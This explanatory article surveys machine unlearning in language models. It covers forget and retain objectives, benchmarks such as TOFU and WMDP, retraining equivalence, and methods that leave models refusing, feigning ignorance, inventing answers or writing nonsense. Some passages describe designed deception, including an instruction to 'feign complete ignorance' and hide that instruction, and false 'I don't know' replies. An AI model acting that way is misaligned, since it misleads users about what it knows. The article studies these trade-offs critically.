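# What a language model should say after unlearning, and why the right answer depends on the application

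## What unlearning is and why it leaves the answer open

Machine unlearning removes chosen data, facts or abilities from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the usual targets are private details, copyrighted text, dangerous technical knowledge and outdated information. A removal request rarely specifies what the model should say instead when someone asks about the removed material. The model could refuse, say "I don't know" or invent an answer, and the person asking would conclude something very different from each.

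A language model works by assigning probabilities to text. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for any run of tokens it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x;\theta) = P(y_1 \mid x;\theta) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1;\theta) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1};\theta)$$

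Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the reply in order. If each token in a ten-token reply has probability 0.99, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.90. Training raises the probability of the text in the training set, much of which comes from the web. If training raises the probability of a passage far enough, the model will reproduce it on request.

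Such a passage is hard to remove because a model doesn't store it as a separate record that can be deleted. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, traces the research back to the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the European Union's privacy regulation. A search engine can honour a request to be forgotten by dropping links from its index. For a language model, the clean solution is to remove the data from the training set and retrain. Liu sees a need for alternatives because retraining is expensive and it takes a lot of work to find everything that has to go, such as every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call complete retraining generally infeasible at this scale. Liu thinks it could sometimes be practical, since a provider that already trains a new base model every year could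 collect removal requests and handle them together.

He also separates two motives. In access revocation, somebody with a claim on the data wants it removed, possibly with proof. In model correction, the developer wants to fix a fault and can settle for good test results. The legal pressure behind access revocation is real but unsettled. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, that a court later overturned the decision, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyrighted content.

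### The two sets and the objective

Most methods start from two collections of examples. The forget set holds the examples, or questions and answers, whose content or influence the developer wants removed. The retain set holds examples on which the model should behave as before. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that the forget set need not come from the original training data, since developers can write it from a general description of the target or extract it from the model itself. A forget set made this way is only a sample of what should be removed, and the request also needs a scope, meaning the range of other questions that the model should treat the same way. A list of English questions does not define that scope. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, show a model that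 returned nonsense to a biology question in English but still gave the information when they asked in Spanish.

The usual objective joins the two sets in one sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(x,y;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

In words: find the parameters that minimise the average forget loss over the forget set $D_f$ plus $\lambda$ times the average retain loss over the retain set $D_r$. The retain loss is typically the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the retained answers a high probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about keeping the rest intact. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, sort them into three families:

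- Likelihood reduction lowers the probability of the old answer, in the simplest version by running the ordinary training step in reverse (gradient ascent).
- Scrambling of internal representations randomises the intermediate values that the model computes when it processes text from the forget set.
- Training on refusals fine-tunes the model on the forget questions, each paired with a stock reply such as "I don't know".

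Only training on refusals specifies a reply in the loss, and even then the developer chooses the wording. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws its replies from a pool of 100 templates. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replaced the target "No idea" with "Don't know that" and got complete forgetting on its test with either. Papers tend to call all such replies refusals, but "I don't know" differs from "I won't tell you" because it can be false about what the model knows.

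### Where the other 0.99 goes

Suppose the model's old answer to a question about someone's address has probability 0.90, and likelihood reduction lowers it to 0.01. Because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, the combined probability of the other replies rises from 0.10 to 0.99. The table gives four illustrative ways of dividing that 0.99 among them.

| Reply | Before | Reworded | Invented | Refusing | Nonsense |
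|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old address, original wording | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Old address, other wording | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A different address | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A refusal | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Everything else, mostly nonsense | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Forget loss (log of the first row) | −0.11 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 |

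The forget loss in the last row is the natural logarithm of the old answer's probability, which is what gradient ascent minimises. It is identical in all four outcomes, including the one in which the user still learns the address. The retain loss does not separate them either, because it is computed on other questions and affects this one only through shared parameters. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) study models that handle images as well as text. They call the formulation underspecified because a low score on the forget set can come from real forgetting, indiscriminate refusal, guessing or a broken model.

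A stricter goal helps only partly. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) requires the total probability of all replies that reveal the knowledge to stay below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, with the model's general capability unchanged. A tolerance of 0.02 rules out the reworded address but still allows the invented address, the refusal and the nonsense.

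When the training objective doesn't specify a reply, the training dynamics determine what the model says. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two likelihood-reduction methods on a small Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors. For a question about which language one author writes in, unlearning cut the probability score of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the same answer in fewer words, "She mainly writes in English". For another question, plain gradient ascent cut the score to 0.00, and the model just repeated the word "always".

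Li and colleagues attribute the first result to a "squeezing effect", in which probability taken from the original sentence moves to alternatives that were already likely, mostly paraphrases. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a two-step version for models whose probability has several peaks. Suppressing the top token first promotes the second most likely one, which may carry the same sensitive content. Suppressing each new top token in turn then scatters the probability over random tokens. On this account, paraphrases and random output are an earlier and a later stage of the same process.

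The unlearning objective does little to determine how a model answers afterwards, which is easiest to see when several models get the same question. *Confess What You Know* (2026) put one question about an invented author to six unlearned versions of a model, which differed in how the forget set was produced. Three versions restated the old fact in slightly different words, one got stuck repeating itself, one made up a false attribute, and one expressed uncertainty. The counts mean little because they come from a single question, but the answers show that unlearning can lead to any of these behaviours.

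### Four cases and five kinds of reply

Whether a given end point is acceptable depends on what the developer removed and why. Four cases cover most of the reasons for removal:

- The home address. A private person finds that a model will state where she lives, and asks the developer to stop it.
- The novel passage. A user pastes in a page of a copyrighted novel and asks for the next passage.
- The hazardous biology question. A user asks for technical knowledge that would help someone to cause an outbreak of disease.
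- The superseded guidance. A model gives medical advice that was standard when its training text appeared and that doctors have since abandoned.

In the home address case, the old answer is correct but harmful to give, whereas in the superseded guidance case it is wrong and a better one exists. Gu and colleagues give a similar example with Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it because of severe cardiovascular risks. After unlearning, a model with scrambled representations made up a description of the drug, and a model trained with likelihood reduction produced repetitive tokens. Neither output would help a patient who still had the drug at home. Researchers call replacing one stored association with another model editing. Qiu and colleagues distinguish it from unlearning on the grounds that editing starts with a target state in mind, while unlearning removes or suppresses information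 without necessarily replacing it.

The home address example shows most clearly how the possible replies differ. Suppose a model used to answer "Where does Marta Ellingham live?" with "12 Quarry Lane, Westbrook" (the person and the address are made up). After unlearning, it could reply in any of the following ways.

| Kind of reply | Sample | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense output | "always always always always" | Nothing. |
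| Refusal | "I won't give out a private person's home address." | That the model will not answer. It makes no claim about what the model knows. |
| Admitted ignorance | "I don't know where Marta Ellingham lives." | That the model lacks the information. This is true or false depending on what the parameters still hold. |
| Substitute | "Marta Ellingham lives at 8 Mill Road, Ashby." | A fact about the world, here a false one, in the tone of an ordinary answer. |
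| Removal notice | "The developer has removed this person's address from the model at her request." | That the model once held the address, that somebody took it out, and why. |

The substitute address may send a stranger to the home of whoever lives at 8 Mill Road. Anyone who asks can learn from the removal notice that there was something to remove. The model can claim less by leaving the reason out of the notice.

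Some developers want the model to hide the restriction instead of giving notice of it. *Cortex* (2026) includes as a baseline a written instruction that lists ten famous people, among them Stephen King and Confucius, and tells the model to "feign complete ignorance" of them and never to reveal that it has instructions to do so. The instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the reply "I don't know who that is" is false by design. A single reply can also combine different kinds of response. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the model to name the protected category, decline, and offer to talk about something else.

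It can be difficult to determine the right reply from what a model would have said had it never seen the data. For example, Liu asks in his essay, "What should the LLM think who Biden is, if not a politician?" He leaves the answer to the practitioner.

### How the question arose

For several years researchers could work on unlearning without facing that choice, because their scores did not depend on it. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reversed the training objective on chosen passages and then measured extraction likelihood, which is the average overlap between runs of tokens in the model's output and runs in the original passage. Low overlap meant success, whatever the output was. The benchmarks that followed mostly kept this outlook, although they cover quite different material:

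- TOFU, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 200 profiles of invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, and some of the profiles serve as the forget set.
- WMDP, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with multiple-choice questions by experts.
- MUSE, from *MUSE* (2024), requires a model to unlearn news articles or a series of books.
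- RWKU, from *RWKU* (2024), takes 200 real famous people as targets, with 13,131 probes of the forgotten knowledge and 11,379 of neighbouring knowledge that should survive.

WMDP's main score is the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right, so it doesn't measure what the model would write to a user in free text. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) explains that on RWKU, less overlap with the reference answer on the forget set counts as better unlearning.

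Liu, Yao and colleagues had already identified the missing reply by 2024. The forget term in their version of the objective includes a symbol for the desired response after unlearning. They report that researchers had tried replacing specific terms with generic words, so that "Quidditch" became "Skyball", or answering "I don't know". They worried that invented words could be hard to tell apart from hallucination (fluent falsehood), and that a model taught to say "I don't know" could also say it in response to questions outside the scope of unlearning. They also acknowledged that the right response is sometimes unknown.

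In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure and specify what a model says after unlearning. In the study with the "always" reply, Li and colleagues had a second language model rate each reply from 0 to 5 on how natural it reads and how far it departs from the old answer. Liao and colleagues require an unlearning target to specify a scope and a response, and Ju and colleagues attach a written target reply to every forget question. Gu and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, ask that the reply match what the model still knows.

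Other recent papers still define forgetting by what the model no longer says. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (August 2026) defines the goal as a model that no longer answers questions about the target but still answers the rest. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) instructs its automatic judge to count information as forgotten whenever the reply lacks the old answer or is incorrect, though it also tells the judge only to detect the information, not to decide whether unlearning succeeded. Under these instructions, a refusal to disclose Marta Ellingham's address, a stranger's address in place of hers, and a line of "always always always" would all get the same mark.

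## Answering as if the data had never been seen

The oldest answer is that, after unlearning, a model should say whatever it would have said without the forgotten data. Researchers define this precisely using the retrained reference, the model a developer would get by training again from scratch without the forget set. This standard determines the reply to every question, including questions nobody thought to list. But the developer doesn't choose those replies, and nobody wants some of them.

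### Exact and approximate definitions

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out the definition in several strengths. Let $D$ be the training set, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ everything else. Training involves chance, since the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact when

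$$\mathcal{L}\big(\text{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, D_f)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(\Theta_{D_r}\big)$$

Here $\Theta_D$ is a model trained on all the data, $\Theta_{D_r}$ is a model trained without the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that a procedure produces. Unlearning must be exactly as likely as retraining to produce any given model, whatever the training set and forget set.

Methods for large models can rarely achieve that. Approximate unlearning only asks that the distance between the two distributions stay below a tolerance $\tau$. The developer may choose the distance, and can measure it on the parameters or on behaviour, meaning the replies to some range of prompts. One common choice comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. It requires, for every set $S$ of models:

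$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_{D_r} \in S] + \delta$$
$$\Pr[\Theta_{D_r} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. For example, let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, and let $S$ be the set of models that answer "12 Quarry Lane" when someone asks where Marta Ellingham lives. Suppose 20% of retraining runs would produce such a model, because the address also appears on a page outside the forget set. The first inequality then allows unlearning to produce such a model in at most 22.2% of runs, and the second requires at least 18.0%.

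Oddly, that lower limit means a method breaks the definition if it suppresses the address more thoroughly than retraining would. A method also breaks it if it always produces a model that refuses when only 5% of retrained models would, because the definition then allows at most about 5.6% of unlearned models to refuse.

*LACUNA* (2026) defines the goal differently. It requires that the output on forget prompts deviate substantially from the undesired reply, that the effect extend to paraphrases, that replies on the retain set stay similar, and that the procedure take less compute than retraining. A model that refuses the forget prompts and their paraphrases, and answers everything else as before, can meet all four requirements. *BLUR* (2025) describes similarity to a model trained from scratch as a loosely defined aim, which researchers check in practice by querying the model many times and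 assessing its answers.

### TOFU's comparison with a retrained model

To test the inequalities directly, a developer would have to retrain a large model many times. TOFU allows a comparison that takes less compute. Because the writers in its dataset are fictional, researchers teach a model about them through fine-tuning, a short further round of training. They can then compare the unlearned model with a reference model fine-tuned only on the writers to be retained.

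Maini and colleagues compare the two models with a quantity called the truth ratio. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) writes it as

$$R_{\text{truth}}(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, $A$ is a set of deliberately wrong versions of it, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent corrects for length. An answer of ten tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability of only 0.35, but its adjusted score is 0.9. If the right answer scores 0.60 and the wrong ones average 0.15, the truth ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the truth. A model with no idea would score them all about equally and have a ratio near 1. Definitions vary a little: *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses a geometric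 mean over the wrong answers, and Yoon and colleagues describe the ratio the other way up.

Computing the ratio for every forget question on both models gives two lists of numbers, which are compared with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. As *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) explains, the test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of questions with a ratio below each value. The forget quality is the test's p-value. For a forget set of 400 questions, a largest gap of 5 percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.7, and a gap of 20 points gives about 2 in ten million. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which is weaker than showing that they are the same, especially when there are few questions.

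Maini and colleagues preferred this ratio to the plain probability of the right answer because two models that never saw the forget set can assign that answer different probabilities, for instance if they started from different random seeds, while their ratios are distributed similarly. However, *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* found that the result depends heavily on whether the researcher scores the original wording of the answer or a paraphrase. The paper proposes comparing the two models' output distributions as a whole instead.

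The truth ratio scores sentences that researchers wrote in advance, so two models can match on it and still give users different replies. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* measures replies more directly, with a plausibility score based on how likely the retrained model would have been to write the unlearned model's reply. Five existing methods all scored lower than the original model, even though the original model had forgotten nothing.

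### Right answers from a model that never saw them

A model retrained without the forgotten data can still answer questions about it correctly, which makes that last result less strange than it looks. One reason, given by Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, is that models generalise, so they may be able to work out a missing example from the retained ones. Another, from Yoon and colleagues, is that the same information may appear elsewhere in the training data as a duplicate, a paraphrase or an independent report.

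Triantafillou and colleagues separate what the forget set contributed from what the model would have known anyway. They use a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right when that example is in its training data, minus the probability when it is left out. Retraining equivalence removes only this difference. An image of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score, since no model would guess that label without having seen it.

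The made-up numbers below illustrate what this means for a reply. A model is asked which language an invented author writes in, and it can partly guess from her name. The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences from the first row, so 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means no overlap.

| Model | Right language | Wrong language | "I don't know" | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
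| Retrained reference | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Unlearned, often right | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unlearned, always "I don't know" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The model that always says "I don't know" is further from the reference than the model that has forgotten nothing. Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about ROUGE, which measures how much of the old answer's wording a reply contains. Retrained models often score above zero because their answers are partly right. Refusing every question brings the score close to zero, which moves the model away from the reference.

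Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish an example's effect on the model's answer to that example from its effect on other answers. If both effects are small, the reference model behaves like the original, and a developer who wants to match it should leave the original alone. If only the first effect is large, the model should lose its answers to the forget examples and keep all the others. If both are large, matching the reference also means losing some answers to examples outside the forget set.

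### When the reference makes something up

In the table, the reference names a wrong language 45% of the time. Language models often guess when they lack information, and Yoon and colleagues accept that removing data can make this worse, since a retrained model may produce plausible errors about whatever the forget set covered. If asked for Marta Ellingham's address, the reference might reply "8 Mill Road, Ashby". A faithful imitation should invent an address about as often as the reference does.

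Fidelity to the reference then conflicts with honesty. Gu and colleagues define honest unlearning as requiring the model to acknowledge its limits stably and consistently on the forget set. When the reference would have guessed, a model can't both match it and admit that it doesn't know. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is a claim about the influence of data, not a guarantee of factual answers. They are right about the definition, but that doesn't help the household at 8 Mill Road.

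The conflict would disappear if the reference itself expressed ignorance, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Editing as Unlearning* that it does. They start from fidelity, the requirement that a successfully unlearned model behave as the base model does on data it has not seen. They add that developers have typically trained today's assistants to express ignorance in such cases. They conclude that the unlearned model should express ignorance in a way that fits the question, which they call a "refusal answer".

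The second premise is an empirical claim about a particular assistant, and it is hard to reconcile with the guessing that Yoon and colleagues expect. A developer could test it by asking the assistant about invented people. Where the claim holds, "as if never seen" leads to "I don't know" only because somebody taught the assistant to say so in earlier training. The paper's sample question, who the president of the USA is, also shows a gap in the argument, because a model retrained without a few examples on that subject would still learn the answer from many other pages. In the sample reply, the model apologises that it "can't provide" the knowledge, which isn't the same as saying it doesn't know.

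*Confess What You Know* uses "Gold-standard" for a model unlearned with the benchmark's original forget set, as opposed to a forget set reconstructed without the data. The label can also mislead, because the model was not retrained. Of the six unlearned models that answered the paper's question about an invented author, the gold-standard model was the one that got stuck repeating itself. It treated the author's name as a term for a person's gender, then repeated that the name is not common in many cultures. In the paper's gradient-ascent runs, the gold-standard model's word overlap with the right answers on the retain set fell from 0.981 to 0.566, a loss one would not expect from a model trained on those answers. The repetition is therefore evidence about the unlearning method and doesn't show what a retrained reference would say.

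### Two proposals for the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for retraining equivalence. Their case has four premises:

1. In earlier machine learning the term had a fixed meaning, with a target (remove the influence of specified examples) and a baseline (the retrained model).
2. Many requests to make a language model forget depend on a policy instead. "Forget bomb-making" could cover only step-by-step instructions or also general chemistry. "Forget Stephen King" could mean his life, his books, quotations or film adaptations. The training data cannot settle such questions.
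3. The influence of data reaches beyond the examples. If a developer trains a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission, the model may become better at mathematics in general. It could then refuse every question in that set and still solve new problems.
4. Common scores count the absence of the old answer as success, so they can't detect influence that remains. Of four leading benchmarks, TOFU compares models with a retrained reference, MUSE does so for privacy leakage but not for memorisation, and RWKU and WMDP do not do so at all.

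They conclude that other goals should have other names, such as suppression, obfuscation, editing and refusal. They also accept an uncomfortable consequence of the third premise. If the retrained model would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model has to become worse too, and a method that preserves the skill solves a different problem.

Yoon and colleagues agree with critics that not answering is often enough when the risk is exposure, but not where the removal has to survive rewording or further training. To the objection that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each request, they reply that a difficult goal is still a distinct goal, and that researchers can use a stated proxy, such as the last saved version of the model from before it was trained on the data. They also accept keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided that each qualifier determines what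 counts as evidence.

Triantafillou and colleagues make a different distinction, between "untraining" and "unlearning". Training reduces a model's error on a finite set of examples, whereas learning reduces its error on the wider distribution that the examples come from. By analogy, untraining reverses the effect of the given examples, and unlearning removes the whole concept or behaviour behind them. In both cases, the reference is a retrained model. For untraining, the developer retrains without the forget set. For unlearning, the developer leaves out every training example of the concept, even if the forget set contains only a few of them.

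Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a data set of shapes that has many circles and few stars. The forget set holds two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still recognises circles, because plenty remain in the data, but it gets the forgotten star wrong. After unlearning, it recognises neither shape. The distinction also matters for the squeezing effect, in which a model stops producing one sentence but still gives the fact in other words. They ask whether this is a failure if the method was only meant to untrain that sentence.

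Yoon and colleagues use "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They class the removal of hazardous knowledge as capability suppression, while Triantafillou and colleagues treat it as a standard example of unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" don't make the distinction clear, because nobody has settled whether they describe the procedure or its outcome. They also think it isn't enough for each paper to state its own problem, because shared definitions would make it easier to choose suitable methods and compare results.

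Their proposal gives concept removal a reference it otherwise lacks, but somebody still has to decide which examples belong to the concept. They concede that a partial forget set doesn't determine this. The second premise of Yoon and colleagues applies here. Whether general chemistry counts as bomb-making is a policy decision, and the reference model depends on that decision.

### The four cases

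For the home address, the result depends on whether the developer finds every copy. If a property listing stays in the training data, the reference model may still answer "12 Quarry Lane", and a faithful model must be able to give the same answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this and treat strict non-disclosure as a separate matter of policy. Leaving out every page with the address would protect Marta Ellingham better, but the reference model might then invent an address.

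This standard works best when a user pastes a page from a novel and asks the model to continue it. A model that never saw the book would write its own continuation, so the user gets a response that doesn't reproduce the author's text. Famous passages are an exception, because such a model could have learned them from reviews and essays that quote them.

Fidelity to a retrained model can produce the wrong reply to the hazardous biology question. A model retrained without a list of dangerous documents might still work out the answer from ordinary biology, and a model that matched it would then give that answer. Removing enough biology to prevent this would also remove knowledge that students and doctors need.

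With superseded medical guidance, this standard fails for a different reason. The training text predates the change in medical opinion, so no part of it contains the new advice. A reference model trained without the old pages would produce a guess, an "I don't know", or the old advice reconstructed from related material. The patient needs the current guidance, which has to come from outside the training text.

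### When nobody can list the data

All these comparisons assume that the developer can identify which training examples to leave out. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) notes that this isn't always possible when the target is knowledge, because similar information may exist elsewhere in the training data. Different guesses about which examples to leave out lead to different references, and so to different correct replies.

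Triantafillou and colleagues point out that researchers often don't control or know the training data of large pretrained models. In RWKU, for example, researchers obtain the text to be forgotten by prompting the model itself. This newly generated text wasn't in the original training set, so removing it changes nothing. On a literal reading, the retrained reference is therefore the original model, which still gives all the old answers.

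Some abilities don't come from a natural set of training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, or finding outlines in an image, which a model can learn from many different kinds of example. They exclude such abilities from their definition because there is no particular model that "never saw" the relevant data, so a developer has no model whose replies to copy.

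## Nonsense output, and the scores that count it as success

A developer who has no reference model to copy can still train a model not to give its old answers. Several of the most common unlearning methods do only that, and afterwards the model often writes repeated tokens or meaningless text when asked about the forgotten material. On some common metrics, this output gets a better score than "I don't know".

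### How a model comes to write nonsense

The simplest of these methods is gradient ascent. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[-\log P(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the usual training loss for the old answer $y$ to the question $x$. The minus sign in front reverses its effect, so training makes the old answer less likely. The formula doesn't specify another answer to replace it.

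The effect is easiest to follow for a single token. A model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step of size $\eta$ would change them by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\big(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = \text{old token}]\big)$$

where the last term is 1 for the old token and 0 for all others. Suppose that after "Marta Ellingham lives at", the token "12" has a probability of 0.90. One step lowers its score by $0.10\eta$ and shares the same amount among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The likeliest alternatives gain most, which fits the squeezing effect that Li and colleagues found. Once "12" has fallen to a probability of 0.01, each step lowers its score by $0.99\eta$. So gradient ascent pushes about ten times harder after the model has stopped giving the address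 than it did at the start, and the loss has no minimum at which training would settle.

The same parameters produce all the model's other text, so this pushing damages that text too. The loss also covers every token of the old answer, so training suppresses "lives" and "at" along with "12". When the model writes a reply, each new token depends on the text it has already generated. One odd token creates a context unlike anything in the training data, and the next token is likely to be odd as well.

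Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows this process down. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. NPO treats the old answer as the rejected reply and leaves out the preferred one. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{P(y\mid x;\theta)}{P(y\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})}\right)\right]$$

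Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses, and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the parameters before unlearning. (This "reference" is the original model, not the retrained one.) If $r$ is the ratio of the old answer's new probability to its original probability, the loss for one example simplifies to $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

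$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. As the old answer becomes less likely, $w$ shrinks. If the probability of each token in a ten-token answer has dropped to a tenth of its original value, then $r = 10^{-10}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top of the range that Fan and colleagues searched, $w$ is then about 0.18. Training still pushes the answer's probability down, though much more weakly, and it still doesn't specify a preferred reply.

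Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\big\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen middle layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its length. The loss is zero when every text in the forget set produces the same random activation. Later layers then receive almost no information about what the user asked, and they turn the random vector into words that have little to do with the question.

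The trigger for this behaviour can be as crude as a single capitalised word. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* used RMU to remove knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster from a small Llama model. In the training data, the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. When asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, the model wrote "in the Answer Answer Answer". It responded this way to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the lowercase word.

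Entropy maximization deliberately trains a model to produce meaningless output. The entropy of a prediction is $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Yuan and colleagues train the model to predict forgotten text as a randomly initialised model would, by guessing. That random model has learned nothing about the forget set, so it can't leak any of it. The developer also doesn't have to work out what a retrained model would say.

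Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, add a stopping point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's prediction at position $t$ of a forgotten text with $N$ tokens. They set $\tau$ to 0.7. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, training then leaves a position alone once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens.

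This loss has no term for the old token, so the old token could keep a probability of 0.35, far above any other, and the entropy would still pass the threshold if the remaining 0.65 were spread evenly over the vocabulary. In practice, though, the average probability of the forgotten answers fell to between 0.002 and 0.015 on the TOFU benchmark with a one-billion-parameter model.

### Targeted and untargeted unlearning

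In a paper first circulated in October 2024, Yuan and colleagues called these methods "untargeted" unlearning and classed training on refusals as "targeted" unlearning. In untargeted unlearning, the developer only requires the model to stop revealing the forget set, and nobody knows in advance how it will respond. In targeted unlearning, the developer specifies the response. In their example, a user asks for a man's home address, and the targeted model answers "Sorry, I don't know" while the untargeted one answers "Blah blah blah".

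They also argued against the usual aim of untargeted methods, which was to approximate a model that never saw the data. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, examine such a model's replies to the forget questions in TOFU, and it classified 74% of them as hallucinations. They recommended that an unlearned model either avoid relevant content altogether, as entropy maximization does, or openly show ignorance.

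A year later, Fan and colleagues kept the two terms in a review of twelve methods. Nine were untargeted, and three trained the model toward a refusal. But the labels describe what the developer trained for, which may differ from what the model does. JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains toward the reply "No idea". When *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* used it to remove four topics one after another from a Llama model, 77.2% of the replies to forget questions were gibberish. One reply began with "No" and continued into the name of the band No Doubt.

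Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, classify unlearning methods by the output each one produces. Their method, Geometric Unlearning, moves the activations for a forgotten subject toward those the model has when it declines to answer or expresses uncertainty. They compared it with six other methods for removing a tenth of TOFU from a small Llama model, and the table shows five of the seven. Exact memorisation is the share of the old answer's tokens that the model still reproduces.

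| Model | Fluency | Exact memorisation | Output type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.855 | 0.974 | Original |
| Gradient ascent | 0.285 | 0.000 | Blank |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training | 0.725 | 0.646 | Substitute |
| NPO | 0.949 | 0.630 | Substitute |
| RMU | 0.687 | 0.594 | Substitute |
| Geometric Unlearning | 0.765 | 0.524 | Refusal or uncertain |

In the table, "blank" covers both empty replies and gibberish, and "substitute" means unrelated content in place of the answer, whether or not a user would take it for an ordinary answer. Each method gets a single label, so the table doesn't show how often a method's output doesn't fit its label. Refusals and statements of ignorance also share a category, although they mean different things.

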